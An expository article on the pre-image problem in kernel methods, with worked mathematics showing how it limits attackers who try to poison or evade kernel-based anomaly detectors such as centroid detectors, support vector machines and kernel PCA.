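# The pre-image problem in kernel methods and what it means for attacks on kernel-based detectors

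## Kernels, feature maps and the detectors built on them

The pre-image problem is the task of finding an input that a kernel method would map to a chosen point. Kernel methods are machine learning techniques that compare objects, such as pictures, network requests or strings of DNA, by treating each as a point in a large geometric space called the feature space. Going from an object to its point is easy, but going back is often impossible because most points in the space correspond to no object. The problem matters for computer security because some systems for detecting attacks use kernel methods, and attackers can choose the objects they submit but can't choose points in the feature space directly.

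Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a detector that can represent each request to a web server as a point in feature space. It keeps the mean of the points in its training data and raises an alarm when a new point lies further than a fixed radius from that mean. An attacker who wants to get a particular malicious request through can try to move the mean towards it by first sending harmless-looking requests that the detector adds to its training data. The best position for each of these points is on the surface of the sphere around the mean, in the direction of the target, but there may be no request whose point lies there. Kloft and Laskov raised this difficulty and judged that an attacker could still get close enough with moderate extra effort. In general, how much the difficulty slows an attacker depends on the kernel, the kind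 of input and the detector.

### Kernels and feature maps

The input space is the set of objects that someone can actually submit to the system. A kernel is a function k(x, y) that takes two members of the input space and returns a number, subject to one condition. There must be a map φ from the input space into some space with an inner product such that

k(x, y) = ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩.

Here φ is the feature map, which maps inputs into the feature space. For lists of numbers, the inner product x·y is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and it determines all lengths and angles. The inputs need not be lists of numbers. *Kernel methods in machine learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) assumes only that the input space is a non-empty set, and it gives kernels for strings, trees and graphs.

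A small example, which also appears in the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), makes the definition less abstract. Let the inputs be pairs of numbers, x = (x₁, x₂) and y = (y₁, y₂), and let k(x, y) = (x·y)². Multiplying out gives

(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂)² = x₁²y₁² + 2x₁x₂y₁y₂ + x₂²y₂².

The right-hand side is the inner product of φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²) with φ(y) = (y₁², √2·y₁y₂, y₂²). So the kernel is an inner product in three dimensions, although computing it takes only the two original coordinates of each point. For x = (1, 2) and y = (3, 1), computing the kernel directly gives (3 + 2)² = 25. Mapping the points first gives φ(x) = (1, 2√2, 4) and φ(y) = (9, 3√2, 1), whose inner product is also 9 + 12 + 4 = 25.

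The saving is small with three coordinates, but it grows quickly with the size of the input and the degree of the kernel. For a picture of 16 by 16 pixels and the kernel (x·y)⁵, the feature map has about 9.5 billion distinct coordinates, one for each product of five pixel values, while computing the kernel takes only one inner product of two 256-dimensional vectors and a fifth power. Any algorithm that uses its data only through inner products can run in feature space by replacing every x·y with k(x, y). Because of this substitution, called the "kernel trick", practitioners almost never compute φ(x).

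A measure of similarity k is a kernel only if it is positive definite, meaning that the sum Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never negative for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any real numbers c₁, …, cₙ. Every function that comes from a feature map φ is positive definite, because the sum equals ‖Σᵢ cᵢφ(xᵢ)‖², the square of a length. Conversely, by the Moore–Aronszajn theorem, every positive definite function has exactly one reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which is a feature space for it.

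The same kernel can have several feature maps. For example, the kernel (x·y)² also arises from the four-dimensional map (x₁², x₁x₂, x₂x₁, x₂²). The choice of map does not affect lengths and angles among the mapped inputs, which depend only on k, but it does change what else the space contains. To avoid ambiguity, "feature space" below means the reproducing kernel Hilbert space unless stated otherwise.

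### Distances, the Gaussian kernel and the reproducing property

Detectors work with distances, and these too need only kernel values, as Honeine and Richard (2011), in *Preimage Problem in Kernel-Based Machine Learning*, point out. The squared distance between two points is the inner product of their difference with itself, so

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² = ⟨φ(x), φ(x)⟩ − 2⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩ + ⟨φ(y), φ(y)⟩ = k(x, x) − 2k(x, y) + k(y, y).

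For the pairs above, this is 25 − 50 + 100 = 75. The explicit coordinates give the same value, since the two points differ by (−8, −√2, 3) and 64 + 2 + 9 = 75.

Most of the work on pre-images uses the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

where σ, the width, sets the distance over which two inputs count as similar. Every input has k(x, x) = 1, so every φ(x) has length 1, and the distance formula shrinks to 2 − 2k(x, y). Two inputs that are one width apart have a kernel value of about 0.61 and lie 0.89 apart in feature space. At three widths the kernel value has dropped to 0.011 and the distance is 1.406, already close to the ceiling of √2 ≈ 1.414 that no pair of inputs can exceed. Beyond a few widths, then, everything is about equally far from everything else. The Gaussian kernel is the usual default, but as *Mathematics of Data Science* warns, it works well only if the user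 tunes σ with care.

The feature space of the Gaussian kernel has infinitely many dimensions, so one cannot write out φ(x) as a list. There is another way to picture it. In a reproducing kernel Hilbert space the points are functions on the input space, and φ(x) is the function k(·, x), which assigns to each input its similarity to x. For the Gaussian kernel that function is a bell-shaped bump with its peak at x. The other members of the space are weighted sums of such bumps, f = Σᵢ αᵢφ(xᵢ), together with the limits of such sums. Taking the inner product of f with φ(x) gives

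⟨f, φ(x)⟩ = Σᵢ αᵢk(xᵢ, x) = f(x).

By the reproducing property, the value of f at an input x equals the inner product of f with the point that represents x in feature space, so f can be treated both as a function that scores inputs and as a direction in that space. A detector with score f only evaluates inner products of f with points that represent some input, so the rest of the space has no effect on its decisions.

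### How detectors use feature space

An anomaly detector learns from normal data and flags whatever looks unlike it. The centroid detector is about the simplest kind. From training inputs x₁, …, xₙ it forms the mean c = (1/n) Σᵢ φ(xᵢ), and it flags a new input x if ‖φ(x) − c‖ is greater than a radius r. The same expansion as before turns the score into kernel values:

‖φ(x) − c‖² = k(x, x) − (2/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

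The last term does not depend on x, and under a Gaussian kernel the first is always 1. That leaves the average similarity between x and the training inputs, and the detector raises an alarm when this average is too low. Kloft and Laskov therefore relate the method to the Parzen window, a standard estimate of probability density that places a small bump on every training example and adds up the bumps. A sphere in feature space can thus correspond to a complicated region of the input space, or even several separate patches if the normal data fall into clusters and σ is small.

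Kloft and Laskov list intrusion detection, wireless sensor networks and jet engine vibration data among the method's applications. In the version they study, the detector keeps learning after deployment, because network traffic changes with the time of day and a fixed model would become outdated. The detector updates the mean with each new input that passes the test. The radius stays fixed at the value the operator chose, usually after reviewing some false alarms.

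With examples of attacks as well as normal data, one could compute a mean for each class and assign a new input to the class with the nearer mean. Hofmann and colleagues use this rule as their first illustration of a kernel algorithm. Its boundary is a hyperplane, the flat surface halfway between the two means. A support vector machine also separates the classes with a hyperplane in feature space, but it chooses the one that leaves the widest margin on either side, with a penalty for examples that violate the margin. Its score is

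f(x) = Σⱼ αⱼyⱼk(sⱼ, x) + b,

where the sⱼ are the support vectors (the training inputs on or inside the margin), yⱼ is +1 or −1 according to the class of sⱼ, the αⱼ are non-negative weights from training, and b is a threshold. The sign of f(x) is the verdict. Other training inputs drop out of the formula entirely, and removing them before training would have left the machine unchanged. Burges and Schölkopf, in *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines*, trained ten such machines on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits, one machine per digit, and ended up with between 757 and 3,053 support vectors in each.

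Kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA) describes normal data by a subspace. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the directions in which a data set varies most, and the kernel version does this in feature space. It produces directions ψ₁, …, ψ_q of length 1, at right angles to one another, and each is again a weighted sum of the training points after subtraction of their mean. The weights come from the eigenvectors of the n-by-n table of kernel values, suitably centred. N'konzi and Klus (2026), in *Solving the pre-image problem in kernel PCA*, write the centred point φ(x) − c as a part inside the subspace plus a remainder at right angles to it, and they mention the detection of out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike the training data, as one use of the method. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the remainder is

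‖φ(x) − c‖² − Σⱼ ⟨φ(x) − c, ψⱼ⟩².

This can serve as an anomaly score. Its first term is the centroid detector's score, and the sum subtracts the part of it that lies along the learned directions. An input can therefore be far from the mean and still pass, provided it is displaced along directions in which normal inputs also vary. As before, all the inner products reduce to kernel values.

Each detector learns a point or direction in feature space of the form Σᵢ αᵢφ(xᵢ). For the centroid, the weights are all 1/n. For the support vector machine, they are αⱼyⱼ on the support vectors and zero elsewhere. Each direction of kernel PCA has its own set of weights. The representer theorem gives a general reason to expect this form. If training selects a function f that fits the data and has a small length ‖f‖, then f can be split into a weighted sum of the φ(xᵢ) and a part at right angles to all of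 them. By the reproducing property, the second part contributes nothing to any value f(xᵢ), so it adds length without improving the fit, and the best f does not contain it. However, a weighted sum of the φ(xᵢ) is usually not equal to φ(x) for any single input x. Under a Gaussian kernel, for example, a sum of bumps with different centres is not a single bump.

### Poisoning, evasion and two kinds of attacker

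Attacks on a learned detector happen either during training or after it. Poisoning adds crafted inputs to the training data to shift what the detector learns. Evasion leaves the trained detector unchanged and alters an input so that the detector misjudges it. In the formulas above, poisoning changes the sum Σᵢ αᵢφ(xᵢ), and evasion changes the x at which the detector evaluates its score. Kloft and Laskov call attacks during training "causative" and those against a deployed system "exploratory". Their example of an exploratory attack is the mimicry attack, in which malicious data imitate innocuous data.

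The poisoner in their analysis can add to the training data by sending traffic that the detector accepts as normal, but cannot edit or delete existing data. They assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the current model exactly, following Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system's security must not depend on keeping its workings secret. The assumption is also realistic for a network detector, since an attacker who listens to the same traffic can train much the same model. The pre-image problem can therefore hinder even a fully informed attacker, who may know exactly which feature-space point would be best but have no input that produces it.

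A feature-space point is realisable if it equals φ(x) for at least one input x. An input-space attacker chooses inputs and so can reach only realisable points. Anyone who attacks a real system through its ordinary interface is an input-space attacker. A feature-space adversary is a hypothetical opponent who can replace φ(x) with φ(x) + δ for any vector δ of length at most ε, even if no input maps to that point. This adversary is useful in proofs because the points it can reach form a simple ball, which contains every realisable point within distance ε of φ(x). A detector that withstands the feature-space adversary therefore also withstands an input-space attacker limited to the same distance. The reverse does not follow, because an attack that succeeds in feature space may not correspond to any input. Both descriptions apply to poisoning as well as evasion.

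### The pre-image problem and where it came from

Bakır, Weston and Schölkopf, in *Learning to Find Pre-Images*, state the problem formally. Given a point Ψ in feature space, find an input x with φ(x) = Ψ. Such an x is an exact pre-image. Since there is often none, the practical version asks for an approximate pre-image, an input z that makes the squared distance ‖Ψ − φ(z)‖² as small as possible. When Ψ is a weighted sum Σᵢ αᵢφ(xᵢ), as learned objects are, the quantity to minimise becomes

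k(z, z) − 2 Σᵢ αᵢk(xᵢ, z) + a constant,

so one can measure how good a candidate z is without ever computing φ. Finding the best z is another matter, since the search runs over the input space, where this expression can have many local minima.

The pre-image problem arose outside security, partly because support vector machines were slow, since they must compare each new input with every support vector. In 1996 Burges and Schölkopf compressed their digit classifiers with the reduced set method, which replaced the learned sum with a much shorter one over new inputs, chosen to keep the two sums close in feature space. With a fiftieth of the vectors, the error rate on 10,000 test digits rose only from 1.0% to 1.1%. Burges and Schölkopf found it striking that the classifiers worked so well, because the match was far from exact. For the first five digits, the optimisation had cut the squared distance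 by a factor of only 2.4 on average before progress became too slow.

The other source was image denoising. Mika et al., in *Kernel PCA and De-Noising in Feature Spaces* (1998), projected a noisy picture's point in feature space onto the leading directions of kernel PCA, hoping to leave the noise in the remainder. The projection is also a point in feature space, so it has to be turned back into pixels to give a clean picture. They noted that this is a special case of the reduced set method, with one new input instead of several. Kwok and Tsang, in *The Pre-Image Problem in Kernel Methods* (2004), added a use close to the centroid detector. They grouped 3,000 handwritten digits into ten clusters in feature space and computed approximate pre-images of the cluster means to see what a typical member of each cluster looked like.

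## Why a chosen feature-space point usually has no matching input, and sometimes has several

Kwok and Tsang had to use approximate pre-images of their cluster means because the mean of many points in feature space is almost never a point that a single picture maps to. Honeine and Richard treat this as part of a wider difficulty: the pre-image problem is generally ill-posed. By Jacques Hadamard's definition, a problem is well-posed if it has a solution, the solution is unique, and it changes continuously with the data. Here the data are the chosen feature-space point Ψ, and the solution is an input x with φ(x) = Ψ. The kernel determines which of the conditions fail.

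It is easy to run the first two failures together. When Kwok and Tsang write that the feature map "is not invertible in general", this could mean that some feature-space points correspond to no input, or that two inputs share a point. The two properties are independent, and kernels on vectors show every combination of them:

| Kernel | Does every feature-space point have a pre-image? | Can two inputs share a point? |
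|---|---|---|
| x·y | yes | no |
| x₁y₁, for pairs of numbers | yes | yes, if they have the same first number |
| Gaussian | no | no |
| (x·y)² | no | yes, x and −x |

If the ideal attack point has no pre-image, the attacker is limited to inputs that map to other points. Shared points help the attacker, because no detector that uses the kernel can separate a harmful input from a harmless one that maps to the same point.

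### Existence

Suppose an input is a list of d numbers and φ is smooth, as it is for the common kernels on vectors. Then φ(x) always lies on a surface of at most d dimensions. For 16-by-16 pictures under the kernel (x·y)⁵, the surface has 256 dimensions and the feature space has billions. A surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it has zero volume, so a point drawn at random from the space lies on it with probability zero. Honeine and Richard give this difference in dimension as the reason why most points have no pre-image. The linear kernel x·y avoids the problem because its feature space is the input space. Real inputs are often more restricted than lists of arbitrary numbers, which makes the attacker's task harder. If each pixel takes one of 256 brightness levels, for example, only finitely many points on the surface have a pre-image.

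The kernel (x·y)² for pairs of numbers is small enough to picture. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ stand for the three coordinates of φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²), every realisable point satisfies

z₂² = 2z₁z₃, with z₁ and z₃ not negative.

These points form a hollow cone with its tip at the origin and its side at 45 degrees to its axis, which runs through (1, 0, 1). Points inside the cone have no pre-image. For example, (1, 0, 1) has none because it makes the left side of the equation 0 and the right side 2, yet it is the sum of two points that do have pre-images, φ(1, 0) = (1, 0, 0) and φ(0, 1) = (0, 0, 1).

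To find the nearest realisable point, let ρ be the length of x. Then φ(x) has squared length ρ⁴ and its inner product with (1, 0, 1) is x₁² + x₂² = ρ², so

‖(1, 0, 1) − φ(x)‖² = 2 − 2ρ² + ρ⁴ = 1 + (ρ² − 1)².

The distance does not depend on the direction of x. It is smallest at ρ = 1, where it equals 1, and every input on the unit circle achieves this minimum. The two inputs used to form the sum are on that circle, so no search could find a closer input than either of them.

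For longer inputs, we can write φ(x) as the d-by-d matrix of all products xᵢxⱼ. A realisable point is then a matrix with at most one non-zero eigenvalue. The mean of many training points usually has several non-zero eigenvalues. Its distance from the nearest realisable point is the square root of the sum of the squares of all its eigenvalues except the largest. This distance is small if the training inputs lie close to a single line through the origin, and large if they spread out evenly in many directions. In the example, (1, 0, 1) corresponds to a matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 1, which again gives a distance of 1.

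The shape of the surface also matters, because an attacker who modifies an input step by step moves along it. *Input space versus feature space in kernel-based methods* (Schölkopf, Mika and colleagues, 1999) reviews what was known about this shape and describes how to compute the surface's metric, g, from the kernel. When x changes by a small step h, φ(x) moves a squared distance of approximately Σᵢⱼ gᵢⱼhᵢhⱼ, where gᵢⱼ is the second derivative of k(x, y) with respect to xᵢ and yⱼ, evaluated at y = x.

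Schölkopf and colleagues used the example of inhomogeneous polynomial kernels, which include a constant, as in (x·y + 1)². When the inputs are single numbers, this kernel's induced metric is g = 4x² + 2. Changing the input by 0.01 therefore moves the feature-space point by about 0.014 from x = 0 and about 0.062 from x = 3. An attacker who can change an input only up to a fixed amount can thus move further in feature space from some starting points than from others.

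Under a Gaussian kernel of width σ, the metric is the same everywhere, so changing an input by a small distance h always moves its point in feature space by about h/σ. Two inputs 10σ apart are ten units apart along the surface, but the straight line between their points is shorter than √2. The surface must keep bending into new dimensions to fit both distances, so an attack that looks like a short straight move in feature space may have no counterpart on the surface.

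### Weighted sums under a Gaussian kernel

For the Gaussian kernel, one can prove much more than the dimension count shows. Each φ(x) has length 1, so all realisable points lie on a sphere around the origin. Every kernel value is positive, so the angle between any two realisable points is less than 90 degrees. These facts exclude −φ(x) for every x. They also exclude the mean of the images of two or more distinct inputs, because averaging different vectors of length 1 gives a vector shorter than 1. They don't determine whether every weighted sum has a matching input, because scaling that mean to length 1 gives a point that still makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with every φ(x).

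Linear independence settles it. The images of distinct inputs x₁, …, xₙ are linearly independent if c₁φ(x₁) + … + cₙφ(xₙ) can be zero only when every cᵢ is zero. To prove this for the Gaussian kernel, write the sum as a function and suppose that

Σᵢ cᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) = 0 for every x.

Multiplying both sides by exp(‖x‖² / 2σ²) leaves Σᵢ bᵢ exp(x·xᵢ / σ²) = 0, where bᵢ is cᵢ times a positive number. For almost any direction u, the numbers u·xᵢ are all different. As x moves to infinity along such a direction, the exponential with the largest u·xᵢ eventually outgrows all the others combined, so the sum can stay at zero only if the coefficient of that exponential is zero. Repeating the argument without that term shows that the remaining coefficients are also zero.

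Linear independence implies that a weighted sum Ψ = Σᵢ αᵢφ(xᵢ) over two or more distinct inputs, with no weight equal to zero, has no exact pre-image. If it had one, some input z would satisfy Σᵢ αᵢφ(xᵢ) − φ(z) = 0. If z is not one of the xᵢ, this contradicts linear independence. If z is one of them, subtracting φ(z) changes only one weight, and at least one of the others is still non-zero, which is again a contradiction. Honeine and Richard call this result well known, and Mika and colleagues used it as their example of why a pre-image may not exist.

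The centroid of a data set with at least two different inputs therefore has no pre-image under a Gaussian kernel. The ideal point for a poisoner has none either. It lies between the centroid c and the target φ(t), so it equals (1 − s)c + sφ(t) for some s between 0 and 1. This is a weighted sum of φ(t) and the images of the training points, with positive weights. The same problem arises in evading a support vector machine. Moving φ(x) straight towards the boundary means subtracting a multiple of Σⱼ αⱼyⱼφ(sⱼ), and unless x is itself a support vector, the result is again a weighted sum over the images of at least two inputs. Kloft and Laskov wrote that the best attack point might have no pre-image. With a Gaussian kernel it certainly has none, so the attacker can only look for an input whose image is close to that point.

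Other kernels do not rule out exact pre-images so completely. When the feature space has finitely many dimensions, enough inputs will always be linearly dependent, and some weighted sums are realisable. For example, the kernel (xy + 1)² on single numbers has the feature map φ(x) = (x², √2·x, 1), and

φ(0) − 3φ(1) + 3φ(2) = (9, 3√2, 1) = φ(3).

The mean of the mapped training inputs still has no matching input. Its first coordinate is the average of the squares, while a realisable point with the same second coordinate would have the square of the average there. The difference is the variance of the training inputs, which is zero only if they are all the same.

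### How far away the nearest input is

For a Gaussian kernel, the reproducing property gives the squared distance from Ψ to φ(z) as

‖Ψ − φ(z)‖² = ‖Ψ‖² − 2Ψ(z) + 1.

Only the middle term depends on z. The best approximate pre-image is therefore the input at which the function Ψ has its highest value.

When σ = 1 and inputs are single numbers, the mean of φ(0) and φ(1) is half the sum of two bumps whose centres are one width apart. They merge into one hump that peaks at 0.5 with height e^(−1/8) ≈ 0.8825. The squared length of the mean is (1 + e^(−1/2))/2 ≈ 0.8033. Its distance to φ(0.5) is √(0.8033 − 1.7650 + 1) ≈ 0.196, compared with 0.444 to φ(0) or φ(1).

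The mean of φ(0) and φ(4) is very different, because those two bumps barely overlap. Their sum has two equal peaks, one very slightly above 0 and the other very slightly below 4. Both inputs give a distance of about 0.707, and choosing between them is arbitrary. The midpoint, 2, would be a poor choice, at a distance of 1.109. The same calculation for other separations gives:

| Separation of the two inputs, in widths | Distance from their mean to the nearest realisable point | Distance from their mean to either original point | Best input, with σ = 1 and the first input at 0 |
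|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.242 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.196 | 0.444 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.595 | 0.658 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.04 or 2.96 |
| 4 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.001 or 3.999 |

If the two originals are at most two widths apart, the single best input lies halfway between them. If they are farther apart, there are two best inputs. At three widths, the best input is barely better than a copy of one of the originals.

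The gap depends only on the ratio of the separation to σ, so kernel width largely determines its size. If the operator of a detector raised σ from 1 to 4, the inputs 0 and 4 would be one width apart, the gap would fall from 0.707 to 0.196, and the best input would be 2. For small separations, the gap shrinks with the square of the ratio, so doubling σ cuts it to about a quarter. An input-space attacker can therefore come close to imitating such a mean under a wide kernel, but under a narrow one can do little more than resubmit something similar to the existing data.

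Choosing a very small σ to exploit this as a defence would also weaken the detector. Suppose that n training inputs are all many kernel widths apart. Each then lies about √(1 − 1/n) from the centroid, and an input unlike any of them lies about √(1 + 1/n) away. For n = 100 these distances are 0.995 and 1.005. The radius has to fit between them, so the detector would flag nearly every new input that was not a close copy of a training example. An operator who reviews false alarms would soon have to widen the kernel or the radius.

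The gap also limits the error an attacker introduces by using the approximation. Under a Gaussian kernel, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the values of Ψ and φ(z) at any input differ by at most ‖Ψ − φ(z)‖. Replacing the mean of φ(0) and φ(1) with φ(0.5) thus changes the value at every input by at most 0.196.

With a Gaussian kernel, though, this difference can't be confined to a few places. In *Bumps and polynomials in RKHSs of translation-invariant kernels*, Karvonen (2021) studied kernels that depend only on x − y and proved that the Gaussian feature space consists of analytic functions, which are so smooth that their values on any small region determine them everywhere. So if Ψ and φ(z) agree throughout even a tiny region, they are equal. He also showed that the feature spaces of Matérn kernels, whose functions are less smooth, contain nonzero functions that are zero outside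 any chosen ball. Adding such a function to φ(z) gives a point that has no pre-image but has the same value as φ(z) at every input outside the ball. An attacker who needed only those values could submit z instead, so the absence of an exact pre-image is not always an obstacle.

Some points do not even have a best approximation. Karvonen also proved that when the input space is unbounded, every function in the feature space of such a kernel tends to zero far from the origin. For example, the point −φ(0) under a Gaussian kernel is a function that is negative everywhere and rises towards zero as its input z moves away from the origin. Whatever input an attacker picks, one further out is a slightly better approximation, and the distance between φ(z) and −φ(0) falls towards √2 without reaching it. This can arise in practice because the weights in a support vector machine have both signs.

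### Uniqueness

Two inputs x and y map to the same feature-space point exactly when the squared distance between their points, k(x, x) − 2k(x, y) + k(y, y), is zero.

The kernel (x·y)ᵖ satisfies this for y = −x whenever p is even, because the even power removes the minus sign. No other pair of different inputs shares a point under these kernels. The normalised linear kernel, x·y/(‖x‖‖y‖), maps many more inputs to the same point. It depends only on the angle between two vectors, so (1, 2), (10, 20) and every other positive multiple of (1, 2) share a point.

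Suppose that a detector describes each computer on a network by how many requests of each kind it sends in an hour, and compares these counts with the normalised linear kernel. A computer that makes three login attempts for every page view then maps to the same feature-space point whether it sends four requests or four million. Both cases get the same score whatever the training data, weights or threshold, because all the detectors described so far compute their scores from kernel values alone. If the detector accepts the four requests, it also accepts the four million. The attacker doesn't need to know what the detector has learned. The operator cannot fix the problem by retraining, but can change the kernel or add a separate check on volume.

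Designers often deliberately choose kernels that map different inputs to the same point. Ignoring length is sensible when comparing the topics of documents, for instance, because a long article and a short one can be about the same thing. But an attacker can then change whatever the kernel ignores without moving the input's point in feature space. The danger depends on which inputs people can submit. Under (x·y)², an input and its negation share a point, but this doesn't matter for a picture with positive pixel values, because negating them doesn't produce a valid picture. If the operator first subtracts the average picture from each input, the negated input can correspond to a valid picture. Kernels that compare strings by counting short pieces can also map different inputs to the same point, and those inputs can be much harder to recognise.

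When several inputs map to the same feature-space point, an attacker can also choose the one that is easiest to produce or that best meets some other requirement.

The Gaussian kernel merges nothing. Its distance formula is 2 − 2k(x, y), which is zero only if k(x, y) = 1, and that happens only if x = y. For a different group of kernels, N'konzi and Klus give a very short proof that rests on the reproducing property. Let πᵢ be the coordinate function that takes an input and returns its i-th number, and assume that πᵢ belongs to the feature space for every i. Then

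⟨φ(x), πᵢ⟩ = πᵢ(x) = xᵢ.

If φ(x) = φ(y), taking the inner product of both sides with πᵢ gives xᵢ = yᵢ. This holds for every i, so x = y. Subtracting the mean of the training points first doesn't change this, since it shifts φ(x) and φ(y) equally.

The proof also shows that if Σⱼ αⱼφ(xⱼ) has an exact pre-image, it must be Σⱼ αⱼxⱼ, the same weighted sum of the inputs. This follows from taking inner products with the coordinate functions. In the earlier example with (xy + 1)², the weights 1, −3 and 3 on the inputs 0, 1 and 2 give 0 − 3 + 6 = 3, the correct pre-image. If no exact pre-image exists, the formula still returns an input, but not necessarily the closest one.

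N'konzi and Klus write that their assumption holds for polynomial kernels in general, which is too broad because their definition allows the constant in the kernel to be zero. Every function in the feature space of (x·y)² takes the same value at x and −x, so the space contains no coordinate functions, and the theorem's conclusion is false for this kernel. A positive constant, as in (x·y + 1)², adds the linear terms that the proof requires.

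The assumption also fails for the Gaussian kernel. If the inputs range over all of space, coordinate functions grow without limit, whereas Karvonen showed that functions in the feature space fade to zero. He also proved that even if the inputs are restricted to a bounded region, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, the Gaussian feature space contains no polynomial except zero, and so no coordinate function, as long as the region has an interior. An earlier version of his paper, *On Non-Inclusion of Certain Functions in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021), credits the Gaussian case to Steinwart et al. (2006) and Minh (2010). For Matérn kernels, the feature space contains all polynomials if the region is bounded and none except zero if it is unbounded.

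Coordinate functions are thus sufficient for uniqueness, but not necessary. The kernel (x·y)³ is another that lacks them but still maps different inputs to different points.

### When an exact pre-image can be computed

Besides the geometry, Schölkopf and colleagues studied how to find exact and approximate pre-images. According to Mika and colleagues, if an exact pre-image exists and one can recover the input-space inner product x·y from the kernel value, then one can construct the pre-image explicitly.

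With the kernel k(x, y) = (x·y)³, an input can be recovered exactly from its feature-space point. Let eᵢ be the input with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. If Ψ = φ(x), then Ψ(eᵢ) = k(x, eᵢ) = xᵢ³, and the cube root gives xᵢ. Doing this for each position recovers the whole input from d values of Ψ. With (x·y)², the same procedure gives only xᵢ², which leaves the signs unknown. Checking pairs of positions recovers the signs relative to one another, but cannot distinguish x from −x, because both map to the same point.

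A Gaussian kernel also allows this reconstruction, because taking a logarithm recovers the distance between two inputs from their kernel value. If Ψ = φ(x), then ‖x − y‖² = −2σ² ln Ψ(y) for any y. The distances from x to the origin and to each eᵢ are enough to locate x.

One can use this to test whether a point has an exact pre-image. For the mean of φ(0) and φ(1) with σ = 1, the value at both 0 and 1 is 0.8033, so a pre-image x would have to be 0.662 from each. The only number equally far from 0 and 1 is 0.5, which is 0.5 from each, so the mean has no exact pre-image. For kernels like these, finding an exact pre-image or showing that there is none takes little computation. Finding the best substitute is harder and requires a search or one of the approximation methods developed since the 1990s.

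### Stability

The reconstruction just described works in theory at any distance, but the logarithm makes it sensitive to small errors when inputs are far apart. Under a Gaussian kernel, two inputs four kernel widths apart have feature-space points 1.41398 apart. At six widths the distance is 1.41421, which matches the upper limit of √2 to seven decimal places. Someone who knows the feature-space distance only to three decimal places cannot tell whether the inputs are four widths apart, six or a thousand.

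More generally, if s is the distance between the inputs in widths and D is the distance between their points, then

s² = −2 ln(1 − D²/2).

A small error in D produces an error in s that is larger by a factor of D/(s·e^(−s²/2)). This factor is about 1.5 when s is one width, 42 at three widths, 1,050 at four and 15 million at six. If the error pushes D above √2, the formula takes the logarithm of a negative number, and no real value of s satisfies it.

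Strictly speaking, exact pre-images under a Gaussian kernel do change continuously. If φ(y) approaches φ(x), then y approaches x. What is missing is a single bound on the amplification that holds for all inputs. Kernels with coordinate functions in their feature space do have such a bound. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|xᵢ − yᵢ| = |⟨φ(x) − φ(y), πᵢ⟩| ≤ ‖πᵢ‖ · ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖,

so an error in feature space grows by at most the fixed factor ‖πᵢ‖ in each coordinate. For (xy + 1)² on single numbers the factor is 1/√2, and the error actually shrinks.

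N'konzi and Klus include the Gaussian kernel in their method by assuming instead that functions in the feature space can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region. These functions can approximate a coordinate function as closely as desired. But because the coordinate function is not in the Gaussian feature space, the lengths of the approximations must grow without limit as they get closer to it, and the error bound grows with them.

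Approximate pre-images can fail Hadamard's third condition. With σ = 1 and weights of 0.501 on φ(0) and 0.499 on φ(4), the higher peak is near 0, so the best input is there. Swapping the weights moves the feature-space point by less than 0.003, but the best input jumps to nearly 4. The cone has a similar discontinuity at (1, 0, 1). Raising the first coordinate slightly puts the best inputs on the first axis, while raising the third puts them on the second axis.

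Having several matching inputs is a problem in image denoising, which aims to recover one particular picture. In *Input Space Regularization Stabilizes Pre-images for Kernel PCA De-noising*, Abrahamsen and Hansen tested three widely used estimators on handwritten digits and found them unstable when the feature map was non-linear. They proposed adding a penalty on distance in the input space to stabilize the result.

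Instability may matter less to an attacker than to someone restoring a picture, because the attacker has no original to recover. If two very different inputs map equally close to Ψ, they approximate it equally well. The choice between them can still matter for poisoning. When the kernel is narrow, an ideal point between the centroid and the target may have one near match close to the target, which the detector would reject, and another close to the normal data, which would hardly move the mean.

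## How to compute the nearest available input

To find the best approximate pre-image of a feature-space point Ψ = Σᵢ αᵢφ(xᵢ), one searches for the input x that minimises

k(x, x) − 2 Σᵢ αᵢk(x, xᵢ).

This expression is, up to a constant, the squared distance from Ψ to φ(x). Checking one candidate takes n + 1 kernel evaluations for n training inputs, but the expression usually has many local minima. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves x a short way downhill, can stop in any of them. Honeine and Richard advise running it many times from different starting points.

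For the kernel (x·y)², we can compute the nearest input directly. As before, we can write Ψ as a matrix, here the sum of each xᵢ's matrix of products, weighted by αᵢ. If λ is its largest eigenvalue and v is a corresponding unit eigenvector, the nearest input is √λ·v, or zero if no eigenvalue is positive. Kwok and Tsang mention an earlier method of this kind, which uses only linear algebra but works only for polynomial kernels of degree two. Other kernels need an iterative search or an approximation.

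### The fixed-point iteration

Under a Gaussian kernel, the best input is the one at which Ψ(x) = Σᵢ αᵢk(x, xᵢ) is highest. At a peak the gradient is zero:

Σᵢ αᵢk(x, xᵢ)(xᵢ − x) / σ² = 0.

Solving for the x inside the bracket gives

x = Σᵢ αᵢk(x, xᵢ)xᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢk(x, xᵢ).

The right-hand side also contains x, so this is not a solution. Mika and colleagues turned it into an algorithm by substituting a guess for x on the right, taking the result as the next guess, and repeating. Each new guess is an average of the training inputs, and an input counts for more if it has a large weight αᵢ or is close to the current guess.

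Suppose the target is the mean of φ(0) and φ(1), with σ = 1, and the first guess is x = 0.2. The kernel values are 0.980 for the input 0 and 0.726 for the input 1, so the next guess is 0.726/(0.980 + 0.726) = 0.426. The following guesses are 0.481, 0.495 and 0.499. Each guess is about a quarter as far from the best input, 0.5, as the one before it.

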